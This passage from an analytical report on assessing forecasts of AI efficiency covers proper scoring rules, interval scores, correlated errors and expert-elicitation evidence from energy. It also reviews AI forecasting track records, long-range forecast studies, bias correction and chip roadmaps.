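The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on near-certain forecasts. The Brier rule penalizes a wrong 99% forecast about one and a half times as much as a wrong 80% forecast, while the logarithmic rule penalizes it almost three times as much. Anyone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score, which later successes cannot offset.

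Both rules are "proper". *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the term: forecasters get their best average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. To see why this holds for the Brier rule, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *b* but states *p*. The score that the forecaster expects is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

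The last term does not depend on *p*, and the squared gap is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *b*.

A rule that seems just as fair can encourage exaggeration. Suppose the assessor used the gap between *p* and *o* without squaring it. A forecaster who thought an outcome 60% likely and said so would expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. Saying 100% instead would improve the expected score to 0.40. The assessor would then see many claims of certainty and could not tell which forecasters meant them.

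Even a proper scoring rule needs many forecasts to show reliably whose probabilities were better. The invented forecaster gives a fourfold gain an 80% chance, while the 2.5-year trend implies 50%. The forecaster's Brier score will be 0.04 if the gain arrives and 0.64 if it doesn't, compared with 0.25 for the trend in either case. The forecaster therefore stands to lose by more than they could win, but if 50% was the right probability, they still have an even chance of winning by luck.

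### Scoring ranges

The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, combines the width of a range with a penalty for missing. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) gives it in this form:

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest limit, if the outcome is outside)

*l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits, and α is the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 10 to the score. Lower scores are again better.

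For efficiency forecasts, the limits and the outcome should be on a log scale. In base 2, each unit is a doubling, so a gain of 4 times counts as 2 and a gain of 8 times as 3. On an ordinary scale, the trend's ten-year range of 4.5 to 57 times would be over seven times as wide as its five-year range of 1.8 to 8.9, and the ten-year forecasts would dominate the average. An ordinary scale would also put a gain of 8 further from 4 than a gain of 2 is, though both differ from 4 by a factor of two.

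The next table scores three 80% ranges for the gain in price-performance by 2031.

| Outcome | Range of 3–6× | Range of 1.8–8.9× | Range of 0.25–64× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.0 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| 8× | 5.2 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| 12× | 11.0 | 6.6 | 8.0 |

When the gain is 8 times, the narrow range misses by 0.415 doublings. Its score is its width of 1, plus 10 × 0.415, or about 5.2. The widest range contains every outcome in the table, but its width gives it a score of 8 each time. That is better than the narrow range's score only when the gain is 12 times, and even then the middle range scores better.

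The factor of 2/α makes honest limits the best choice. If the forecaster raises the top of an 80% range by a hundredth of a doubling, the extra width always adds 0.01 to the penalty, but the change removes 0.1 whenever the outcome lies above the top. Raising the top therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of an outcome above it is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster sees a 10% chance of an outcome above the range and a 10% chance of one below it.

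The assessor should therefore ask for two limits, with a 10% chance that the result falls below the lower one and a 10% chance that it falls above the upper one. Many people would instead give the shortest range they think has an 80% chance of containing the result, which is different when the possibilities are lopsided. According to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), no scoring rule ensures that forecasters get their best expected score by honestly reporting that shortest range.

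Floor claims give only a lower limit. *Building Trees for Probabilistic Prediction via Scoring Rules* (2024) includes a one-sided interval score for upper limits. An equivalent score for an 80% floor gives a penalty of 0.2 for each doubling by which the outcome exceeds the floor and 0.8 for each doubling by which it falls short. The worked example has a floor of 4 times, while the trend supports an 80% floor of 2.4. If the gain is 7 times, the penalty is 0.16 for the floor of 4 and 0.31 for the floor of 2.4, which was needlessly cautious. If the gain is 3 times, the penalty is 0.33 for the floor of 4 and 0.06 for the floor of 2.4.

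Some forecasters publish probabilities for every possible outcome. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) describes a score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to a weighted combination of interval scores for ranges of every width. Whichever score the assessor uses, they should report coverage and average width with it. These show whether a bad score came from ranges that missed the outcome or ranges that were too wide, and readers can understand them without knowing the score's formula.

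### How many independent tests a record contains

The 3.3% figure for five hits in ten assumed that the outcomes were independent, but forecasts of hardware, software and prices made in the same year do not have independent outcomes.

Forecasts of AI efficiency can miss together, partly because some are built on others. The price of a fixed capability depends on chips, software and margins, so if chips improve by half as much as the forecaster expected, a price forecast built on the same chip forecast will also be too optimistic by a factor of two. Changes in AI investment also affect several forecasts at once. Investment pays for new chips, more researchers and larger training runs, and some software gains grow with the size of the run, so a collapse in investment would hurt all of these. Forecasters also rely on the same published data and are influenced by the optimism or pessimism of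 the year in which they write.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the average correlation between hits is ρ, then *n* forecasts contain about as much information on coverage as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.26, ten forecasts are worth three. A calibrated forecaster would get one hit or none in three independent tests about 10% of the time, and two or fewer 49% of the time. Five hits in ten would then be only weak evidence of overconfidence. Publishing more forecasts in the same year would hardly help, since at this correlation even a hundred are worth fewer than four.

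The two lines of the worked example overlap still more, because everything that happens before 2032 affects both. In the trend model with independent yearly shocks, each line has a 50% chance of succeeding, but there is a 79% chance that both succeed or both fail, compared with 50% if the lines were independent. An assessor who has seen the first succeed therefore learns little more from the second success.

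Projections of solar power costs are an extreme case of shared error. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year, which made solar systems about 80% cheaper over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. All the projections came from nine modelling teams, and models of this type often included a minimum cost or a maximum speed of construction that proved too strict. The modellers did not mean these projections as forecasts, but anyone who used them that way and was reassured by how many there were would have been relying on a handful of assumptions.

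The best way to reduce the risk that forecasts all fail for the same reason is to spread them over many years and many kinds of technology. When that is impossible, the assessor can group forecasts that would fail for the same reason and report results for both individual forecasts and groups. Five-year forecasts made in 2026 and 2028 still share three years of events, so even sets of forecasts made in different years are only partly independent.

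### Scoring an uncertain outcome

All these scores need an outcome, and for algorithmic efficiency there may be several. The assessor can list the plausible outcomes, give each a weight, score the forecast against each one and take the weighted average of the scores.

This example assigns an 80% probability to the earlier forecast that algorithmic efficiency will improve at least 100-fold by the end of 2031. It assumes that three measurements then show gains of 41-fold, 180-fold and 7,800-fold, the results of continuing the rates from the MIT experiments, Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone study, respectively. The table weights the three measurements equally. It also scores two 80% ranges, one chosen for illustration and the other taken from the trend model.

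| Measured gain | At least 100×, at 80% (Brier) | 50–1,000× (interval score) | 12–4,700× (interval score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41× | 0.64 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| 180× | 0.04 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 7,800× | 0.04 | 34.0 | 15.9 |
| Average | 0.24 | 15.2 | 11.0 |

The floor claim's average score is 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. It beats a 50% forecast only if the assessor gives the lowest measurement a weight below 35%. The wider range has a better average score than the narrower one, but the narrower one scores better under two of the three measurements. A fair report would give the averages and add that both comparisons depend on which measurement is right.

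Averaging the measurements before scoring would hide this. Their geometric mean is about 390-fold, so the floor claim would look like a clear success and the narrower range would contain the outcome.

The assessor should publish the list of studies and their weights before seeing the results, since a small change in weights can change the verdict. Forecasters who know that the outcome will be uncertain should also widen their ranges, because they are predicting the studies' results, including any errors.

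### How well experts' ranges held up in energy

The closest evidence on experts' ranges comes from energy, where researchers have repeatedly asked specialists to forecast the cost of a technology and some of the forecast dates have passed. They usually use expert elicitation, a structured survey in which each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert estimates of technology costs with four statistical models that extend past costs by time or by the amount installed, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They generated forecasts from various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water, according to *How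 reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from the EU's research news service, CORDIS.

The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a calibrated method's ranges should have contained about nine outcomes in ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, though some of the experts' ranges also contained it. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, the Italian climate research centre where one of the researchers worked, reports that the models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. Yet the experts expressed more confidence, since their ranges were generally narrower than the models' when Meng and colleagues produced forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies.

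Experts' and models' middle estimates of the 2019 cost were both too high for five of the six technologies. If the six errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least five would go in the same direction 22% of the time. They were not independent, and *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* suggests that they had a common cause in policies, markets and social pressure that changed the whole energy sector.

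The gap between experts and models is better evidence than the direction of the errors, because experts and models faced the same surprises. Even so, six related technologies in one period are a small sample, and the researchers warn against concluding that models are usually better. Wider ranges also raise coverage. The models' middle estimates were closer too, which suggests that wider ranges were not their only advantage, but a full comparison would need interval scores.

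Forecasters can share a large error, as they did with onshore wind power. In a 2015 survey, experts gave a low estimate of its future cost and thought there was only a 10% chance that the actual cost would fall below it. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that costs did fall below that estimate, and that virtually all other forecasts of the time missed too. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in October 2025, cites recent studies that still find many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

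### What changes experts' confidence

The way researchers question experts affects how wide their ranges are. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, combined 16 surveys in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of five energy technologies. They measured each range as

(*P*₉₀ − *P*₁₀)/*P*₅₀

where *P*₁₀, *P*₅₀ and *P*₉₀ are the expert's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If an expert's middle estimate is 10 cents and the range runs from 6 to 15, the measure is 0.9.

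Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than experts surveyed online or by post, after allowing for differences between technologies and experts. Their ranges were wider mainly because their best-case costs were lower, while their worst cases were almost the same. In an efficiency forecast, a lower best-case cost corresponds to a higher upper end of the range. Nemet and colleagues think a good interviewer leads experts to consider technical possibilities they would otherwise overlook, though experts who agree to an interview may already have broader views.

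Interviews produced wider ranges than the remote surveys, even though the surveys were carefully designed to prevent overconfidence. One online survey on nuclear power asked for the 90th and 10th percentiles before the middle estimate, so that experts would not start from a best guess and add a little on each side. It then had them imagine, in six steps, how the true value could fall outside their range.

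Which experts are asked matters less, and the effect depends on the technology. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than industry experts' ranges, mostly because of nuclear power. European experts' ranges were about 12% narrower than those of American experts, mostly because of biofuels. Experts were least certain about carbon capture, where their ranges were 63% wider than for solar power.

In the surveys, experts also estimated costs under different levels of public research funding. Higher funding lowered their best-case estimates for most of the technologies but did not reliably narrow the ranges. Experts became less certain about solar power and more certain about biofuels. The money now going into AI research may therefore not make AI efficiency easier to predict.

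The surveys concern costs in 2030, so none of this shows which experts gave ranges of the right width. But the costs that Meng and colleagues checked mostly came out lower than experts expected, so wider ranges with more optimistic best cases would have included more of them.

Asking experts a different question may help more than asking the same one in person. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts rated how complex a technology's parts are and how much each needs customising, and researchers used cost records for similar technologies to turn those ratings into cost ranges. For solar panels, onshore wind and another form of solar power, the ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. In AI, a chip engineer might judge more reliably how much faster memory can become than what a dollar of computation will buy in 2036.

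### How far the energy results apply to AI

The finding that experts' ranges are too narrow probably carries over best to AI, since nothing about it seems specific to energy. The 2022 tournament is consistent with it, because the superforecasters' 90% range for software progress did not overlap Epoch AI's later 80% range.

The direction of the errors is a less reliable guide. Forecasts of AI efficiency from 2020 to 2023 were also mostly too low, but this was partly because of an investment boom, whereas energy forecasts were too pessimistic partly because of new policies. If investment collapsed, AI forecasts could prove too high, as the chip industry's roadmaps did when clock speeds stopped rising.

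Similar technologies can improve at very different rates. Solar and onshore wind power both generate electricity for the same customers and benefit from many of the same policies. Yet Baumgärtner and Farmer report that since the 1980s the average cost of solar power has fallen about a hundredfold and that of onshore wind only about tenfold. Someone who had used solar power as the base rate for wind would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about ten.

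AI forecasts also need wider ranges than those that worked for energy, for two reasons. First, solar, wind and battery costs have fallen by around 10% a year, while AI hardware and especially software have improved much faster, and fast-improving technologies are more erratic. Second, researchers can look up what a wind farm cost, but estimates of past AI software progress differ severalfold.

### Judging a forecast before its date

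Nobody can score the worked example's 2036 forecast for another ten years, but interim checkpoints can show whether it is going wrong. The forecaster should publish ranges for these checkpoints in advance. For the end of 2028, the trend model with independent shocks gives a middle estimate of 1.74 times, with an 80% range of 1.1 to 2.8 times.

The assessor can then update the probability of reaching 4 times by the end of 2031. The table adds two yearly changes to the 15 on record and keeps the volatility at 0.23.

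| Gain by the end of 2028 | Chance of at least 4× by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1.5× | 35% |
| 1.74× | 50% |
| 3× | 92% |

Checkpoints don't add independent tests, because early good or bad luck stays in the final result. In this model, the errors at two and five years have a correlation of about 0.7. A checkpoint that falls just before buyers move to a new generation of chips, as one in mid-2024 would have done, can also make the assessor much too pessimistic.

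Readers can compare the forecast with a simple trend on the day it appears. Farmer and Lafond's model gives a full set of probabilities and has passed a large hindcast, which few individual forecasters can match. Way and colleagues applied a related method, based on cumulative production, to past data on solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers. For the first three, most later costs fell inside the method's 95% ranges. Its forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but those ranges were already wide because the record was short and erratic.

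A forecaster may have good reasons to depart from the trend, such as knowing about a chip that has not yet gone on sale, but should state them. The assessor can later compare the forecaster's Brier score with the trend's. If the forecaster scores no better than the trend over many forecasts, the reasons did not improve accuracy. The assessor must choose the trend and its starting year in advance, because if several trends are tried, one will probably beat the forecaster by luck.

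The remaining checks are for contradictions. Besides comparing the widths of the five-year and ten-year ranges, the assessor can ask how likely the 2036 line is if the 2031 line fails. If the forecaster answers 20%, and the 2031 line has a 20% chance of failing, those cases contribute 4 points (0.2 × 20%) to the overall 60%. The other 56 points must come from the cases where the 2031 line succeeds, so the forecaster must give the 2036 line a 70% chance after a success in 2031. If the forecaster finds 90% more natural, the overall figure should be 76%, and at least one of the stated numbers is wrong.

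Forecasts of different quantities can also contradict each other. Suppose someone expects that by 2031 chips will become 4 times cheaper per unit of computation, better software will cut the computation needed to run a model of fixed capability 100-fold, and the price of that capability will fall only 50-fold. If chips account for the whole cost, the cost falls 400-fold, so the ratio of price to cost would have to rise eightfold. A forecaster who does not expect sellers' margins to grow that much has to change one of the three numbers.

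## Whether short-range accuracy supports trust in longer forecasts

People who forecast ten years ahead have often also made predictions for the next year or two. Readers tend to treat accurate short-range predictions as a reason to believe the longer forecast. To test whether they should, researchers need forecasts for both near and distant dates from the same people, and must wait for the distant dates to arrive.

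### The tournament's first results

One aim of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was to find out whether short-range accuracy is associated with particular long-range beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the first results, which cover 38 of the 172 questions. The 169 participants made their forecasts in 2022, and the last of these outcomes came in mid-2025, so the results cover forecasts of at most about three years.

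Four of the questions were about tests of AI ability, and AI did better on all four than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
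| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same advances in language models led to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

These questions measure capability, meaning what the best model can do at any cost. Someone can underestimate capability by underestimating efficiency or how much companies will spend. The averages exclude the tournament's questions about training efficiency and the price of computation.

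The same superforecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but it actually cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was about 10,000. Climate experts were even further off, with forecasts of $3.50 and 600,000 tonnes. In both fields, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

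Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

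Many of the questions favored the simple rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would do badly on AI efficiency, though one that extends the trend might still do well.

Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so keeping only the most accurate participants would produce roughly the same long-range forecasts as keeping only the least accurate. Accurate forecasters may still be better at long range, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the next questions fall due. These again include hydrogen costs and carbon capture, and will give the same people an eight-year record.

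### Records of one or two years

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI helped review the results.

| Item | What it measures | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | Capability | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Capability | 40% | 40.7% |
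| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Capability | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Capability | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Capability | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | Public opinion | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five capability forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Revenue was the largest underestimate, and the survey caused part of the error. It gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, and threefold growth from there would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

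Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They tended to predict higher test scores than the others but were no more accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much they can infer from those scores about human-level AI. Similarly, two people forecasting efficiency might predict the same chip prices for 2027 while only one of them expects physical limits to stop progress before 2036.

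The grading of *AI 2027* shows how much the result from a short record can depend on how it is summarised. The AI Futures Project averaged over categories of prediction and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concern computation, where progress was mostly on schedule. With more data, the group's preliminary estimate for July 2026 rose to about 75%. Of the predictions in these records, those about computation are the closest to efficiency, though they do not measure it directly.

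A third review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In an earlier survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

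Todd also scored his own forecasts from August 2025. Three outcomes fell inside his ranges, and the other two showed much faster progress than he had allowed for. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey had forecast the same test almost perfectly seven months before him. So although many groups of forecasters underestimated AI, not all did, even on a single test. His article covers capability, revenue and how much people use AI at work, not efficiency.

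The longest series of one-year forecasts comes from the annual State of AI Report, which has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions did not include probabilities, so this count cannot be used to assess their calibration.

### Forecasts for ten years and more

Researchers have found it hard to learn from old long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for reviews of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that most of the forecasts gave no probabilities and many were too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". A more precise forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the population sources that reviewers found had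 no figures for exactly that year.

In 2002, Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were "very likely" to appear by the end of the century. Fewer than half appeared in time. About 80% of those in computers and communications did, which Albright attributed largely to long, steady trends in the underlying technology. That is encouraging for forecasts of AI efficiency, but Kahn and Wiener predicted that certain products would exist, not how fast anything would improve. If "very likely" meant at least 90%, they were also overconfident, even about computers and communications.

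In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared a larger set of technology forecasts to see what made some more accurate than others. Of nine attributes, only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did better than expert opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. They concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses.

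Muehlhauser does not find that last comparison convincing. A random guess is right a third of the time on a question with three possible answers, but no such figure exists for a claim like "400 cities will pass a million". The researchers have to assume one, and the result depends on their assumption. Muehlhauser commissioned Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts. Mullins registered the study's plan in advance, but many of the same problems made its results hard to interpret.

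Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting avoids most of these problems, but little of it concerns long horizons. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead, and "long-term" in his 2005 book on expert judgement usually meant three to five years. Muehlhauser notes that accuracy in the book only moved towards chance, and by less than he had assumed, though people sometimes cite it as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

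The best test so far, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), used leftover questions from the same project to score forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to declare that it had nuclear weapons. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, as well as 40 questions about secessions and changes to national borders. The table gives average Brier scores across the three horizons (lower is better).

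| Subject | Specialists | Others | Growth in error per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

The nuclear specialists led after five years and still led after 25, although their score worsened from 0.02 to 0.05. The border specialists did not lead at any horizon, and errors on border questions grew two and a half times as fast. At 25 years, the border forecasts scored about 0.15. A forecaster who assigned every question the true frequency of change as its probability, which nobody could have known in 1997, would have scored about 0.17.

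Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for forecasters who do well early. This is the most direct support for trusting a short record, but it comes from a few dozen people forecasting on two topics. The researchers also chose questions about things that change rarely, but not too rarely, to give forecasters a fair chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero.

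The ranking also depended on how history happened to turn out. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, and their Brier score on that question was better, at 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

The study also found a weakness in longer forecasts that a short record cannot reveal. A 10% risk in each five-year period compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who saw a risk of 10% or more in the first five years raised their estimates for later dates by less than a constant risk implies. A forecaster could therefore judge correctly how likely chip progress is to stall by 2031 and still underestimate the risk for 2036.

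### How much a short record is worth

A forecaster's accuracy over one to three years is good evidence of whether their starting figures were right. A forecaster who starts from an outdated price will usually be wrong within a year, and the same error would affect a ten-year forecast. Cotra's first figure for computation per dollar and the superforecasters' reliance on an old Wikipedia article are errors of this kind.

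Short records are much weaker evidence about the rate of improvement. Suppose one forecaster expects price-performance to grow 32% a year and another expects 49%. They predict gains of 2.3 and 3.3 times after three years, and 16 and 54 times after ten. In the trend model with a volatility of 0.23, yearly shocks typically move the three-year result by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even a gain of exactly 3.3 times would be only 1.5 times as likely under the faster rate as under the slower one. A reader who started with no preference should then give the second forecaster a 60% chance of having the better rate. If the outcome matched the second forecast exactly after ten years, that chance would rise only to 80%.

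A short record of accurate forecasts gives almost no evidence about whether a trend will break. Anyone who forecast processor clock speeds by extending past growth would have had a good record until about 2003, just before the method failed. A good record is therefore a reason to use a forecaster's current data and one-year ranges, and a weak reason to prefer their growth rate, but it does not support a narrow range for 2036.

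How much a forecaster's record supports trust also depends on its subject. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the technical and political predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kokotajlo was right about chatbots developing into agents and about the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and neither happened as he described. The essay's five-year record is impressive, though people pay attention to it partly because so much of it came true.

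Nardo argues that AI's future increasingly depends on politics and economics, where the same people have a worse forecasting record. One such question for efficiency is whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt the chip supply.

### Correcting for the direction of past errors

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI progress as an anomaly. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Because this error recurs every year, it is useful information, and a reader could correct for it by raising the forecasters' next estimate.

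Todd's experience supports this argument, because he could identify two causes of his errors. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. On the scale that suits such tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

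Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasts have a bias to correct. If one unexpected boom caused most of the errors, several years of low forecasts are little more evidence of bias than a single low forecast would be. Forecasters may also have adjusted already. Todd's own median for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. If that figure already accounts for past errors, a reader who raised it further would be correcting for them twice.

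Forecasts can also change direction quickly. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their expected dates later during 2025, and in February 2026 they found that progress had been slower than in their scenario. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

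In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic to conclude that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The November estimate covered only one measure at one company, whereas the February grading covered many measures. Still, anyone who had slowed down every part of the scenario in response to the February result would have made its forecast of this speed-up less accurate.

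Efficiency forecasts have also erred in both directions. The chip industry's clock-speed forecasts were far too high, while the superforecasters have so far underestimated how fast price-performance would improve. In energy, experts expected too little from solar power and too much from hydrogen. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late.

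A partial correction allows for both possibilities. If *B* is the typical size of lasting bias and *V* the typical size of luck in one independent episode, both on a log scale, the best correction after *n* episodes is the average past error multiplied by

*B*²/(*B*² + *V*²/*n*)

If bias and luck are equally large, a reader should correct for half the past error after one episode and 80% of it after four. The errors since 2020 probably count as closer to one episode than to four.

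Suppose earlier five-year forecasts of price-performance had been too low by a factor of 2. Correcting for half of that error on a log scale means multiplying the next forecast by 1.4. In the worked example, the middle estimate for 2031 would rise from 4 to 5.7 times, and the chance of at least a fourfold gain would rise from 50% to about 72%, still below the forecaster's 80%. If investment then collapsed and price-performance only doubled, the correction would have increased the error from a factor of 2 to 2.8.

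Finding the cause of a forecasting error is safer than adjusting the next forecast for the error's direction, because a reader can replace an outdated price or growth rate without guessing whether the forecaster's bias will last. If nobody can find a cause, it is better to widen the forecast's range at both ends, and to widen it more on the side where most past outcomes fell.

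## Reasons for more confidence in five years than in ten

The hypothetical forecaster's confidence falls from 80% for 2031 to 60% for 2036, although both minimum gains require the same rate of improvement. A steady trend would not explain the drop, so the forecaster must either know something about the next five years that they don't know about the following five, or expect the trend to change. Forecasters give several reasons of both kinds, some of which apply as much to 2031 as to 2036.

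### Chips that companies have already announced

Designing a chip takes years, and so does building a factory to make it, so companies have already settled much of what they will sell in 2028. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The company plans Rubin Ultra chips for 2027 and a later generation called Feynman. Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA*, expects Intel to do part of the manufacturing for Feynman. That is trade-press rumour, but if it is true, Nvidia is already arranging production. If Feynman follows Rubin Ultra by a year or two, these plans reach to about 2028 or 2029, which covers around half of the time to 2031 and a quarter of the time to 2036.

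Suppose the forecaster in the worked example knew exactly what price-performance will be at the end of 2028. In the trend model, the 80% range for 2031 would shrink by more than a quarter on a log scale, and the range for 2036 by about a sixth.

A narrower range makes a fourfold gain more likely only if the announced chips are ahead of the trend. The trend implies a gain of 1.74 times by the end of 2028, but a gain of 2.4 times by then would justify the forecaster's 80% for 2031. It would also raise the chance of a 16-fold gain by 2036, but only to 72%, because an early lead has less effect over a longer period. Good knowledge of coming products is therefore a sound reason to be less confident about 2036 than about 2031, though it explains less than half of the forecaster's drop in confidence.

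Nobody has knowledge that exact, because products arrive late. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis as reporting a delay of more than 12 months to Kyber, a server rack that Nvidia designed to hold 144 of its Rubin Ultra chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shown the system on stage only three months earlier. The company replied that "our roadmap is intact", but Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang did not address the rumoured delay. The chips may still arrive on time even if the rack is late. But at the worked example's pace, a one-year delay to a new generation of chips would cut the gain at a fixed date by about a quarter. A gain of 4.5 times would become 3.4, and the 2031 forecast would fail.

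Chip roadmaps also leave out prices. Shilov reports that Nvidia has revised its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year because its costs are rising. If the next chip is twice as fast but costs 60% more, its price-performance rises by only 25%. Shilov also puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which is good evidence that factories will make many chips, but not that the chips will perform well for their price. Plans for more distant years can depend on solutions that engineers have not yet found, as the industry's failed clock-speed roadmap did.

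### Gains that can happen only once

Engineers can switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic only once. A forecaster who knows that chipmakers have not yet used such a gain can expect fast progress until it runs out. Cotra's sixfold gain from specialised chips was of this kind. She expected it within five to ten years of 2020, so chipmakers may have used much of it before the worked example's baseline in late 2026.

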